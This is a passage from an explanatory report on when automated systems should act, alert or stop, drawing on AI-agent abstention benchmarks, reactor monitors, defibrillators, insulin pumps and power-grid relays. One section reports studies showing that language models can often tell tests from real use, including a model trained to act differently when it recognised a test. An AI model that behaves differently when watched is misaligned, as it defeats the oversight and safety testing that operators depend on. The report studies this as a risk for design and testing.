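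These were office-type decisions with no physical process running, and stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models and still found large gaps. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and stop on the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models completed 81 per cent of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59 per cent of the tasks where they should have stopped.

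The agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. When the problem emerged during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence. Some pairs involved a broken tool, which is a form of fault injection, and models got between 25 and 76 per cent of those right. These were computer tasks in a sandbox, but a plant can copy the design. It could give the agent two recordings of the same batch that differ only in the flow-meter reading, and require a trip in one and no action in the other.

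Writing the threshold into the agent's instructions is a poor way to control the agent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the stated penalty for a mistake far outweighed the reward. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the share by less than one percentage point. A tester who saw only the 91 per cent might conclude that the models were following a cautious threshold, when they were responding to the added line. Testers need to change the threshold and check that the decisions change with it.

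The threshold can instead be set in ordinary software outside the model. Derner built such a gate for robots that receive written instructions. The language model supplies the evidence, a statistical step turns it into probabilities, and a table of penalties determines whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. For example, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If clear and unsafe are the only possibilities, the robot may act only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95 per cent. An operator can change the threshold by changing the penalties, without retraining anything.

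The gate carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In new settings, its loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. The tests used small models and written scenes instead of real robots. Each decision also took eleven calls to the model, and that delay could matter when the reactor is heating up.

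### How many tests a rare failure needs

A record of 142 instructions without a mistake is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2 per cent. If a system fails with probability *q* on each demand, it succeeds on *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on *q* is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, and it is very close to 3/*n*.

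Any failure during the test raises the number of demands needed:

| Failures in the test | To show less than 10% | To show less than 1% | To show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 demands | 299 demands | about 3,000 demands |
| One | 46 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| Two | 61 | 628 | about 6,300 |

Showing that the monitor meets the reactor's limit of 1 missed trip in 10 therefore takes 29 cooling losses without a miss. Waiting for that many real losses at one reactor would take 58 years. A company with 100 similar reactors would have 29 in about seven months, and could count them together if every reactor used the same model and the model did not change.

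Much stricter targets are difficult to demonstrate by testing. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a nuclear plant whose protection software was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The licence depended on qualitative arguments, but the company also volunteered a statistical demonstration. Showing that the software meets this target takes about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95 per cent confidence and about 4,600 for 99 per cent. A report by the Finnish Centre for Radiation and Nuclear Safety quotes a requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 demands without a failure.

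When engineers cannot test a whole system often enough, they can test its parts. Bishop and Povyakalo's *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* shows how to combine failure-free tests of separate components into a bound on the whole system's probability of failure, and how to divide a fixed number of tests among the components. At the reactor, engineers could test the model on thousands of simulated failures and the trip valve on a few dozen real closures. They would also have to test the connection between the two, because both could pass their own tests even if the model's commands never reached the valve.

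Spurious trips depend on time in service as well as on the number of demands. If a monitor causes none in *T* unit-years (one reactor for *T* years, or *T* reactors for one year), the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*T* a year. One clean year in shadow mode is therefore just enough to show that the reactor's monitor meets its limit of three a year. A good monitor may still fail this test, because one with a true rate of one spurious trip a year has only a 37 per cent chance of a clean first year. If it causes three in three years, as expected, the bound is 2.6 a year, within the limit. A monitor with a true rate of three a year will almost never pass, so the supplier should aim well below the limit.

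### When the tests differ from service

The figures above hold only if the test demands are independent and resemble those in service. Thousands of simulated failures may be variants of only a few situations. *RESCUE* tested its main controllers on 481 variants of only ten basic tasks. When it treated variants of the same task as related, the upper end of the likely range for one monitor's extra penalty, measured in resets, doubled from 0.14 to 0.28. A tester who generates 3,000 cooling losses by slightly changing the temperature in ten recorded ones has much less evidence than 3,000 independent losses would provide.

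Shared faults also weaken the evidence that a backup monitor will catch what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each pass 300 separate tests, so each probably misses less than 1 per cent of failures. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss the same failure less than 1 time in 10,000, but this is valid only if their misses are independent, and shared faults would make them dependent. Running both monitors on the same 300 failures tests the pair directly. If at least one monitor catches each failure, the pair probably misses less than 1 per cent. Showing a rate below 0.01 per cent without assuming independence takes about 30,000 test failures, with none missed by both.

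A simulator can also produce failures in the wrong proportions. Suppose the reactor's monitor misses 1 per cent of pump failures and 20 per cent of slow blockages. If 95 per cent of simulated cooling losses are pump failures and the rest are blockages, the monitor will miss about 2 per cent of simulated losses. If blockages cause 40 per cent of real losses and pump failures cause the rest, it will miss 8.6 per cent of those. Testers should report results for each cause separately and weight them by how often each cause appears in maintenance records. The simulator's physics may also be wrong. *OperAItor* leaves for future work the mismatch between its simulated plant and a real one, and the effect of slow decisions by the agent.

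Language models add another difficulty because they can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 records of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

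A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one study found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. Another group deliberately trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the effect of recognising a test varied in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety tests usually assume that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use.

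A plant should not assume that an agent that trips correctly in an obvious drill will do the same on an ordinary night shift. Testers can make drills more like real operation by replaying real logs with their usual gaps and clutter and by removing labels such as "scenario 12". They can also compare the agent's actions in simulation with its actions in shadow mode, on live data. These steps don't prove that the agent cannot tell a test from real operation, which is another reason to keep the limits on its actions in separate software.

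### Drift and retesting

Test results may no longer hold if the monitor or the plant changes. Once the monitor is in service, staff can watch for drift by counting false alarms. At the expected rate of about 50 a year, there should be 12 or 13 in a quarter. Twenty or more would occur only about 3 per cent of the time at that rate, but 87 per cent of the time if the true rate had doubled, so 20 is a sensible number at which to investigate.

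A fall in false alarms may mean that the model has improved, or that it has become less sensitive and begun to miss real failures, which nobody will notice until the cooling fails. To find out which, the plant can add a recorded failure to a copy of the live data each week and check that a second copy of the monitor detects it. This second monitor has no connection to the valves and sends no alerts to the control room, so the check cannot trip the reactor or distract the operator.

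After a model update, the count of successful demands restarts from zero, because the old record belongs to a different system. Repeating the old tests will reveal some new faults, but developers may have tuned the new version on those tests, so the plant also needs new test cases. It should run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one before switching over.

A model that performs better in general still needs this testing. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies and found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at stopping when they should, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

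Changes outside the model can matter as much as changes to it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the same model asked the user a question in 31.8 per cent of runs under one company's software and in 10.5 per cent under another's. Moon trained a model to abstain according to a threshold, but adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A plant that uses a language-model monitor should therefore test and approve the prompt, surrounding software and settings along with the model, and retest if any of them changes.

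### Extending and withdrawing authority

The plant can now set conditions for each increase in the monitor's authority. For the reactor, they might be:

| New authority | Evidence required first |
|---|---|
| Send alerts | No misses in 29 varied cooling losses with hardware in the loop, and a false-alarm rate in shadow mode that operators can handle |
| Cut the feed and start the standby pump | Drills that confirm the operator's response, and a correct reaction to every injected sensor and link fault |
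| Trip at the deadline | Operators clear 29 false alarms in a row in time |
| Trip at 8.7 per cent | Calibration checked for each recipe, and a shadow record that meets the limit on spurious trips |

While the monitor is only allowed to alert people, software can keep recording the trips it would have made, so the evidence for the last step builds up during the earlier ones. The company may accept less certainty about spurious trips than about missed ones, because a spurious trip costs $500,000 and a missed one costs $50 million. A year with one would-be trip shows, at 80 per cent confidence, that the rate is below three a year.

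A monitor that should fail these conditions can pass by chance if the supplier keeps submitting new versions. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which concerns learned controllers for industrial processes, argues that a company should deploy a controller only when it has controlled the chance of approving one wrongly. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of failures has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing the 29-demand test. If the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 38 per cent. The company can reduce this chance by deciding beforehand how many attempts to allow and making each test harder. To keep it to 5 per cent over ten attempts, the company would have to require each version to pass 51 demands without a miss.

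Withdrawing a monitor's authority to act should require less evidence than granting it, at least where another safeguard can take over. A monitor that met its limit would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of causing three or more spurious trips in its first two months, so three would be a good reason to return it to only alerting people while engineers investigate. Operators should do the same immediately after a command outside the permitted list, an unapproved change to the software or a failed weekly check. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, which helps them avoid overreacting. At the reactor, the design is expected to produce about a hundred false alarms for each real one, so that ratio doesn't mean the monitor has deteriorated.

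If the monitor fails to trip on a real cooling loss, the plant should not remove the monitor's authority to trip, because it then could not act on any later loss. The plant should instead stop relying on the monitor, for instance by running at a lower feed rate or adding a conventional interlock until engineers have found the cause. The monitor should then pass the original tests again before the plant relies on it.

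## Medical devices

A needless reactor trip costs the owner $500,000 but leaves the reactor in its safe state. A needless shock from a defibrillator hurts the patient it is meant to protect, and an insulin pump that stops without cause can put its user in hospital. In these devices, the harm from a needless action (*S*) and the loss from an untreated hazard (*L*) therefore fall on the same person, so a designer can't make the device safer just by letting it act more readily.

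### How an implanted defibrillator decides to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire into the heart. It measures the time between heartbeats. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the heart must beat faster than a programmed rate for a programmed time before the device treats it. The device may then compare the timing and shape of the electrical signals to work out whether the fast rhythm began in the lower chambers (the ventricles), where it can kill, or the upper chambers (the atria), where it is usually much less dangerous. If the rhythm appears to be ventricular, many devices first try antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses that often restores a normal rhythm without a shock.

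The most dangerous rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent with each minute without a shock. No doctor can receive an alert, diagnose the rhythm and respond in time. The chance that an alerted person succeeds, *r*, is therefore close to zero, so the device should act whenever the probability of a deadly rhythm is above *S*/*L*. This threshold is low because death is much worse than a shock.

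Ventricular tachycardia is fast but more organised than ventricular fibrillation. Many patients stay conscious during it, and many episodes end without treatment. But doctors used to program ICDs to treat it almost at once. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that low rate limits and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death, and accepted that these settings would cause more needless shocks.

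### What a needless shock does to the patient

An implanted defibrillator gives an inappropriate shock when it responds to something other than a ventricular arrhythmia that meets its programmed criteria. The usual cause is a fast atrial rhythm. In the MADIT II trial, atrial rhythms accounted for more than 80 per cent of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Inappropriate shocks can also occur because the device counts one heartbeat twice or registers electrical noise from a damaged wire as a heartbeat.

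The patient is often awake, and the shock can be traumatic. It may also damage the heart. Proposed mechanisms include a weakened heart muscle, arrhythmias that the shock sets off, and blood clots. In MADIT II, patients who received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death from any cause.

The shocks may not have caused that doubling, because patients with atrial fibrillation, the most common of these fast atrial rhythms, may be sicker to begin with. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a comparison that supports this explanation, in which repeated shocks for atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis but shocks caused by a failed wire were not. If the electricity were the main cause of the extra deaths, both groups should have done badly. Only a trial that changed how often the devices acted could distinguish between the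 two explanations.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Moss and colleagues published that trial, the Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy, in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the same kinds of device. All were at risk of a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia, but none had had one before. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device began treatment.

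| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the results were:

| Programming | Patients | Received inappropriate therapy | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
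| High-rate | 500 | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 5% | 24 (4.9%) |

High-rate programming cut the risk of a first inappropriate therapy (pacing or a shock) by 79 per cent and the risk of death by 55 per cent, or about one fewer death for every 29 patients. The delayed group also had fewer deaths than the conventional group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The two new settings reduced needless treatment in different ways. A limit of 200 beats a minute excludes many atrial rhythms, because they seldom drive the ventricles that fast. A delay gives a harmless rhythm time to end and gives the device more beats from which to identify it. Treatment for real ventricular arrhythmias also fell, from 22 per cent of patients in the conventional group to 9 per cent with the high rate limit and 6 per cent with the delay. Patients came to no extra harm, so the American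 College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower ventricular arrhythmias end by themselves. Many treatments that doctors had classed as appropriate were therefore unnecessary.

A small extension of the cost calculation shows when waiting pays. Let *e* be the share of detected rhythms that end during the delay, and *D* the extra harm that the delay does to a patient whose rhythm continues. Waiting is better when

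*eS* > (1 − *e*)*D*

The fall from 22 to 6 per cent suggests that *e* was around 0.7 in the delayed group, although these are percentages of patients, not episodes. With that value, waiting is worthwhile if *D* is less than about 2.3 times *S*. At 180 beats a minute, the heart usually still pumps enough blood for a minute's delay to do little harm. At 250 it may not pump enough, and the rhythm is less likely to end on its own, so the trial allowed a delay of only 2.5 seconds.

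It is less clear why fewer patients died. The shocks and pacing may have done harm, or chance may have exaggerated a real but smaller benefit. When Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later analyzed the same patients in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, they started from the position that the cause had not been fully evaluated. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for MADIT-RIT, but the trial is not the only evidence that devices had been acting too readily.

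### What other studies and newer settings added

An earlier study, PREPARE, gave 700 patients more lenient settings, including a rate limit of 182 beats a minute, and compared them with patients from two other trials. In the first year, 9 per cent of the PREPARE patients received a shock, against 17 per cent of the comparison patients, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*. Fainting from arrhythmias did not increase. PREPARE did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

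ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to defibrillators that differed only in how long a fast heartbeat had to last before treatment began. Standard devices began treatment when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were fast, while the others waited for 30 of 40. At 190 beats a minute, 18 beats take just under six seconds and 30 take about nine and a half. The longer wait, less than four extra seconds at that rate, reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

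*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose doctors went further and programmed their ICDs to treat nothing below 220 beats a minute. The rate of inappropriate therapy was 2 per cent a year. Symptomatic arrhythmias between 170 and 220 beats a minute were rare, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry had no control group, and 500 patients are too few to rule out an occasional death.

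After MADIT-RIT, recommended settings moved in the same direction. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, an analysis of a Japanese registry, describes the newer advice as treating heart rates above 200 to 250 beats a minute and, from 170, either waiting 60 seconds before treating or only monitoring. A patient who has already had a dangerous tachycardia at 180 still needs treatment to start at a lower rate. Pacing also remains in use. In the APPRAISE ATP trial (2024), patients whose devices used pacing before a shock had a lower risk of a first shock than those whose devices only gave shocks.

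Many patients received their ICDs before these trials, and their devices keep the old settings until somebody reprograms them to follow the new advice. A company that revises its monitor's action threshold likewise has to update every site where the old threshold is in use.

In an editorial on MADIT-RIT, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait "for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias. This is good advice where most detected events are harmless or brief, as they are for an ICD at moderate heart rates. But it would be bad advice for the reactor, because a cooling failure does not end by itself and each minute of waiting leaves less time in which a trip would still work.

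### Letting a conscious patient stop the shock

A wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is a vest with electrodes that rest on the skin. Doctors prescribe it for weeks or months to people whose risk of sudden cardiac death may be temporary. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* reports that when the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds an alarm and shows a warning. A conscious patient can delay the shock by pressing a response button. If the patient has fainted and does not press it, the vest gives a shock, and it can give up to five in one episode.

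This veto design has an unusual advantage, because the patient's response helps show whether a shock is needed. A patient who can press a button on request has a working circulation at that moment, so the press is evidence that a shock is not yet necessary, even if the patient doesn't understand the arrhythmia. The reactor lacks this advantage, since an operator who clears an alarm may be wrong about the pump. A patient who has the alarm against their body and doesn't answer it may well be unconscious, so a missing response is also evidence.

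Four studies show how often the vest gave a shock. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* covers a cohort of about 6,000 people, and *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers a European registry called WEARIT-II-Europe. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* reports the Heart Failure Optimization study. *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* summarises the results of the fourth study, VEST, a randomised trial in people who had recently had a heart attack.

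| Study | Patients with the vest | Shocked for a ventricular arrhythmia | Shocked inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cohort | about 6,000 | 94 | 26 (0.4%) |
| WEARIT-II-Europe | 781 | 10 | 2 (0.3%) |
| Heart Failure Optimization | 1,300 | 7 | 9 (0.7%) |
| VEST | 1,524 | 20 | 9 (0.6%) |

The rate in the large cohort was 26 people in 1,124 years of wear, or 2.3 per 100 years, close to the rate in the registry of ICDs that treated nothing below 220 beats a minute. That is impressive for a device that reads the heart through the skin, although the two groups of patients differed. But in the Heart Failure Optimization study, the vest shocked more people inappropriately than appropriately.

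In WEARIT-II-Europe, 22 patients used the button to prevent shocks in 47 episodes, while the vest gave 15 shocks, two of them inappropriate. Of the 47 episodes, 23 were atrial rhythms, so without the button the vest might have given as many as 25 inappropriate shocks, though some of the episodes might have ended before the shock.

None of these studies reports a death caused by a patient wrongly withholding a shock. In the large cohort, patients stopped the vest from delivering a shock during 242 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, all of which ended on their own. If the episodes were independent, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of wrongly withheld shocks would be about 1.2 per cent. But the episodes occurred in only 70 patients, and one patient's episodes probably resemble each other, so a limit of about 4 per cent is safer. This limit applies only to patients whom doctors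 judged able to follow the instructions.

A bigger problem is that people take the vest off. VEST found no significant difference in deaths from arrhythmia between the vest group and the control group, and the investigators thought that poor adherence might explain it. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time. In the Heart Failure Optimization study, two people had a cardiac arrest without the vest on, and one died.

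False alarms are one reason people stop wearing the defibrillator vest. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reports 3,019 false alarms at one hospital, in 78 of 134 patients, or about 39 per affected patient. The alarms can interrupt sleep and cause anxiety. Each one seems a minor burden because the patient can answer it with one press of a button. But if repeated false alarms lead the patient to take the vest off, the device can neither alert nor act, whatever the value of *r*.

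### Why an insulin pump may stop more freely than it may add

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control the glucose in their blood. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person confused or unconscious. Too little causes high glucose, which usually becomes dangerous more slowly. An automated system has a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a program that controls how much insulin the pump delivers.

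The first automatic action that companies sold was stopping the insulin pump. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes an early model that sounded an alarm when glucose was low and suspended insulin for up to two hours if the user did not respond. Low glucose that lasts two to four hours can cause seizures, and a user who is asleep or unconscious may not hear the alarm, so *r* is low at night. In trials at the time, needless suspensions had caused only mildly high glucose, and the pump could start again.

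Adding insulin by mistake is worse than pausing it by mistake because nobody can remove insulin from the body once the pump has delivered it. The dose keeps lowering glucose for hours, and the device cannot give sugar to raise it. Both *S* and the difficulty of undoing the action are therefore larger for an extra dose than for a pause. Automated systems now do add insulin, but within limits that account for earlier doses still taking effect.

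Newer pumps predict low glucose from the recent trend and stop delivering insulin before it occurs. They no longer have to alert the user first and wait to see whether the user responds. According to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, some pumps restart as soon as glucose begins to rise, while others restart after a fixed time or when predicted glucose improves.

### What the suspension trials found

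*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of automatic insulin suspension with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised trials, of which manufacturers funded five and gave equipment or other support to three more. In PROLOG (2018), a trial of predictive suspension, 103 people used their pumps at home for three weeks with the feature on and three weeks with it off. They spent a median of 2.6 per cent of the time below 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood with it on and 3.2 per cent with it off, a difference of about nine minutes a day, and their average glucose did not rise.

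Nine minutes is a small average, but the benefit comes mostly on nights when glucose would have fallen furthest. The simpler pumps, which act only once glucose is already low, have also reduced hypoglycaemia, though *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a slight increase in high glucose.

A pump that is allowed only to stop insulin cannot correct high glucose. In *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Beck and colleagues studied 109 people who had used full automatic control for six months, and assigned some of them to predictive suspension alone. After three months, that group spent about 6 percentage points less time in the target range than those who kept full control, or nearly an hour and a half less a day. Time at very low levels was similar. Since the restriction did not make these users noticeably safer from hypoglycaemia,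 the trial is a good argument for letting a well-tested pump add insulin within limits.

The pump still has to alert the user to problems it can't fix by changing the insulin flow. If glucose keeps falling after the insulin has stopped, the user has to eat sugar. The user also has to deal with a lost sensor signal, an empty reservoir or a blocked tube.

### When stopping is not a safe state

The blocked-tube alarm shows the danger of designing a device on the assumption that stopping is safe. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. The pumps could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October, the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class.

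Suspending insulin does little harm when the tube really is blocked, because little insulin is reaching the user anyway. When the alarm is false, the suspension stops a pump that was working. The early low-glucose feature also stopped the pump when nobody answered, but for two hours at most. After a false blockage alarm, the insulin stayed off until the user responded, so a sleeping user could go all night without it.

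At the reactor, only a person may restart the process after a trip, because a tripped reactor endangers nobody while it is shut down. The opposite rule makes more sense for equipment with no safe state. An insulin pump that stops on uncertain evidence should test the tube again and resume by itself if insulin flows, or at least alert a second person after a few minutes. According to MedTech Dive, an earlier software fault in the same model could also stop delivery by wrongly detecting a failed motor, and the manufacturer had reported four serious injuries.

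Other faults could cause wrong doses. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025) reproduces the record of a defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose when two pump models used a particular glucose sensor. In another case, the software misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in the sensor data and could deliver too much or too little insulin.

A faulty sensor can still cause harm when a person makes the decision. Abbott recalled glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat sugar they did not need. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. These counts do not show that sensors are more dangerous than pumps, because the recall notices do not give comparable figures for how many people used each product.

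### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from a patient's own measurements. Besides insulin pumps, its examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen and machines that control anaesthetic drugs. The guidance is not binding, and it warns that implanted devices may need further considerations. It asks manufacturers to think through several problems that the reactor's specification also had to settle:

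| Problem | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| The control program asks for too much | Limit the dose, the total over time and how fast the dose can change. Count what the device has given but the body has not yet responded to. |
| A sensor or other part fails | Switch to a defined fallback mode, and don't obstruct a user who takes over. |
| The fallback needs a person | Allow for that person's reaction time, access and training, and test whether users can do the task. |
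| The device changes mode | Tell the user why, what it is doing now and what treatment it has already given. |
| Something goes wrong | Record the measurements, mode changes and user actions so that investigators can find the cause. |

The fallback can keep the device running instead of stopping it. If a sensor comes loose, a device that gives a drug can continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user. Similarly, a machine that mixes anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21 per cent oxygen, about the level in ordinary air, whatever its control program calculates.

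The guidance also warns that a device can mask a patient's decline by giving more and more of a drug to keep blood pressure steady. The blood-pressure alarm does not sound because the pressure is normal. The FDA therefore recommends showing the current and past doses, with an alarm where necessary. The reactor's ordinary controller masks a fault in the same way when it opens the cooling valve to keep the temperature at 80°C.

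A sensor that is accurate enough to display a number may not be accurate enough to control treatment. A nurse can disregard an implausible reading, but a closed-loop system may change the dose before anyone notices. The FDA advises manufacturers to check the sensor again for use in controlling treatment, even if regulators have already cleared it as a separate device. A company that connects an existing monitor to a valve should likewise check that the monitor is accurate enough to control it.

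The guidance is much less helpful on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and to discuss their test plans with the agency. It sets no error limits and makes no specific recommendations for a learned controller.

### Learned algorithms that treat and those that alert

Learned controllers have begun to reach patients, but evidence about them is still limited. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reproduce the decisions of a conventional insulin controller. In a crossover trial with 15 people, glucose stayed in range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. This shows that a network can copy a good controller under supervision, but 15 people are far too few to reveal rare dosing errors. The notices for the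 2025 and 2026 pump recalls describe software defects and false detections but don't attribute any of them to machine learning, so the recalls are not evidence about learned models.

In hospitals, machine learning models more often calculate a patient's risk, and the staff decide on treatment. The Epic Deterioration Index, for example, uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient will become critically ill. A nurse or doctor who sees a high score normally decides whether to call the rapid response team, a group of specialists who come to the bedside.

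Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied hospitals where software notified the rapid response team directly when a patient's score was high enough, without waiting for staff to decide. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18 per cent reduction in mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality among inpatients* (Cheng En Xi, 2026) makes clear that the study found an association, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall. The teams also received more calls.

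This design suits the risks well. The software calls a team, which examines the patient before anyone gives a drug. A needless call wastes the team's time but does little direct harm to the patient, so *S* is small. The automatic call also removes a step where a busy nurse might miss the score. A needless call can still delay care for another patient who needs the team, so a hospital should count needless calls as well as deaths.

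*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that complex models offered negligible benefits over standard clinical scores when hospitals applied them to all patients. Alerts are also more likely to be real when a model monitors only high-risk patients, because more of them deteriorate. If a model detects 80 per cent of deteriorating patients and gives false alarms for 5 per cent of the rest, about one alert in seven is real when 1 per cent of patients are deteriorating, and nearly two in three are real when 10 per cent are.

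A model can also stay accurate in a new hospital but produce too many alerts. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that predicts delirium, a state of sudden confusion. It remained accurate at a second hospital without retraining, but its high false-positive rate threatened to burden the nurses. Alarm fatigue can then lower *r* for every alarm on the ward, including those from older monitors that were working well. Before switching on such a model, a hospital should run it in shadow mode for a few weeks, count the alerts per nurse, and raise the threshold or narrow the group of patients if the nurses could not answer them all.

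## Power grids and gas pipelines

An implanted defibrillator acts on one patient, but a power grid has thousands of automatic devices on the same network. When one of them trips, disconnecting a line or a power station, the current and voltage change at the others. The harm from a trip, *S*, therefore depends partly on how the neighbouring devices respond.

### Dependability and security

A protective relay is an interlock for electrical equipment. It measures current and voltage, and when they indicate a fault, such as a line touching a tree, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. On high-voltage lines this usually takes about a tenth of a second. No operator could respond to an alert that quickly, so *r* is zero and the relay should trip whenever the probability of a fault is above *S*/*L*.

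Engineers judge a relay by its dependability, which is how certain it is to trip when it should, and its security, which is how certain it is not to trip otherwise. A more sensitive setting usually makes a relay more dependable but less secure, although voting among several relays can reduce this tradeoff, as it does for the reactor's thermometers.

Grid engineers have traditionally favoured dependability. They plan a grid to survive the loss of any one line or power station, so a single needless trip normally does little harm. If the nearest relays don't clear a short circuit, it can destroy equipment, and relays further away then have to disconnect a larger area.

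This reasoning is weaker when several things go wrong together. *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, describes a broken wire that tripped a major line. A couple of minutes later, generation fell unexpectedly in one part of the grid and other lines became increasingly overloaded. Large disturbances also test many relays at once. If 1,000 relays each have a 0.1 per cent chance of tripping wrongly, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

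A simple model shows how this changes the action threshold. Suppose each trip causes *m* further trips on average. If *m* is below 1, the average total, including the first trip, is 1/(1 − *m*), which is two trips when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *m* stays above 1, the trips can continue until little remains connected.

In an invented example, a relay's needless trip costs $10,000 and an uncleared fault costs $10 million. On a calm day the relay should trip when the probability of a fault is above 0.1 per cent. When *m* is 0.9, a needless trip costs ten times as much, so the threshold rises to 1 per cent. In practice the rise would be smaller, because an uncleared fault also does more damage on a stressed grid. But most relays keep the same settings whether the grid is calm or stressed.

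### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines near Cleveland, Ohio, sagged into trees and tripped between 3:05 and 3:41 pm. The faults were real, so these trips were correct. The power moved to the remaining lines, which became overloaded.

At 4:05 pm another line, Sammis–Star, tripped although it had no fault. Its relay divided voltage by current and tripped the line when the ratio fell too low, as it does in a short circuit, when voltage drops and current rises. The relay also covered faults well beyond the far end of its own line, in case the relays there failed. To detect those distant faults, it had to trip at a higher ratio, closer to the ratio on a heavily loaded line.

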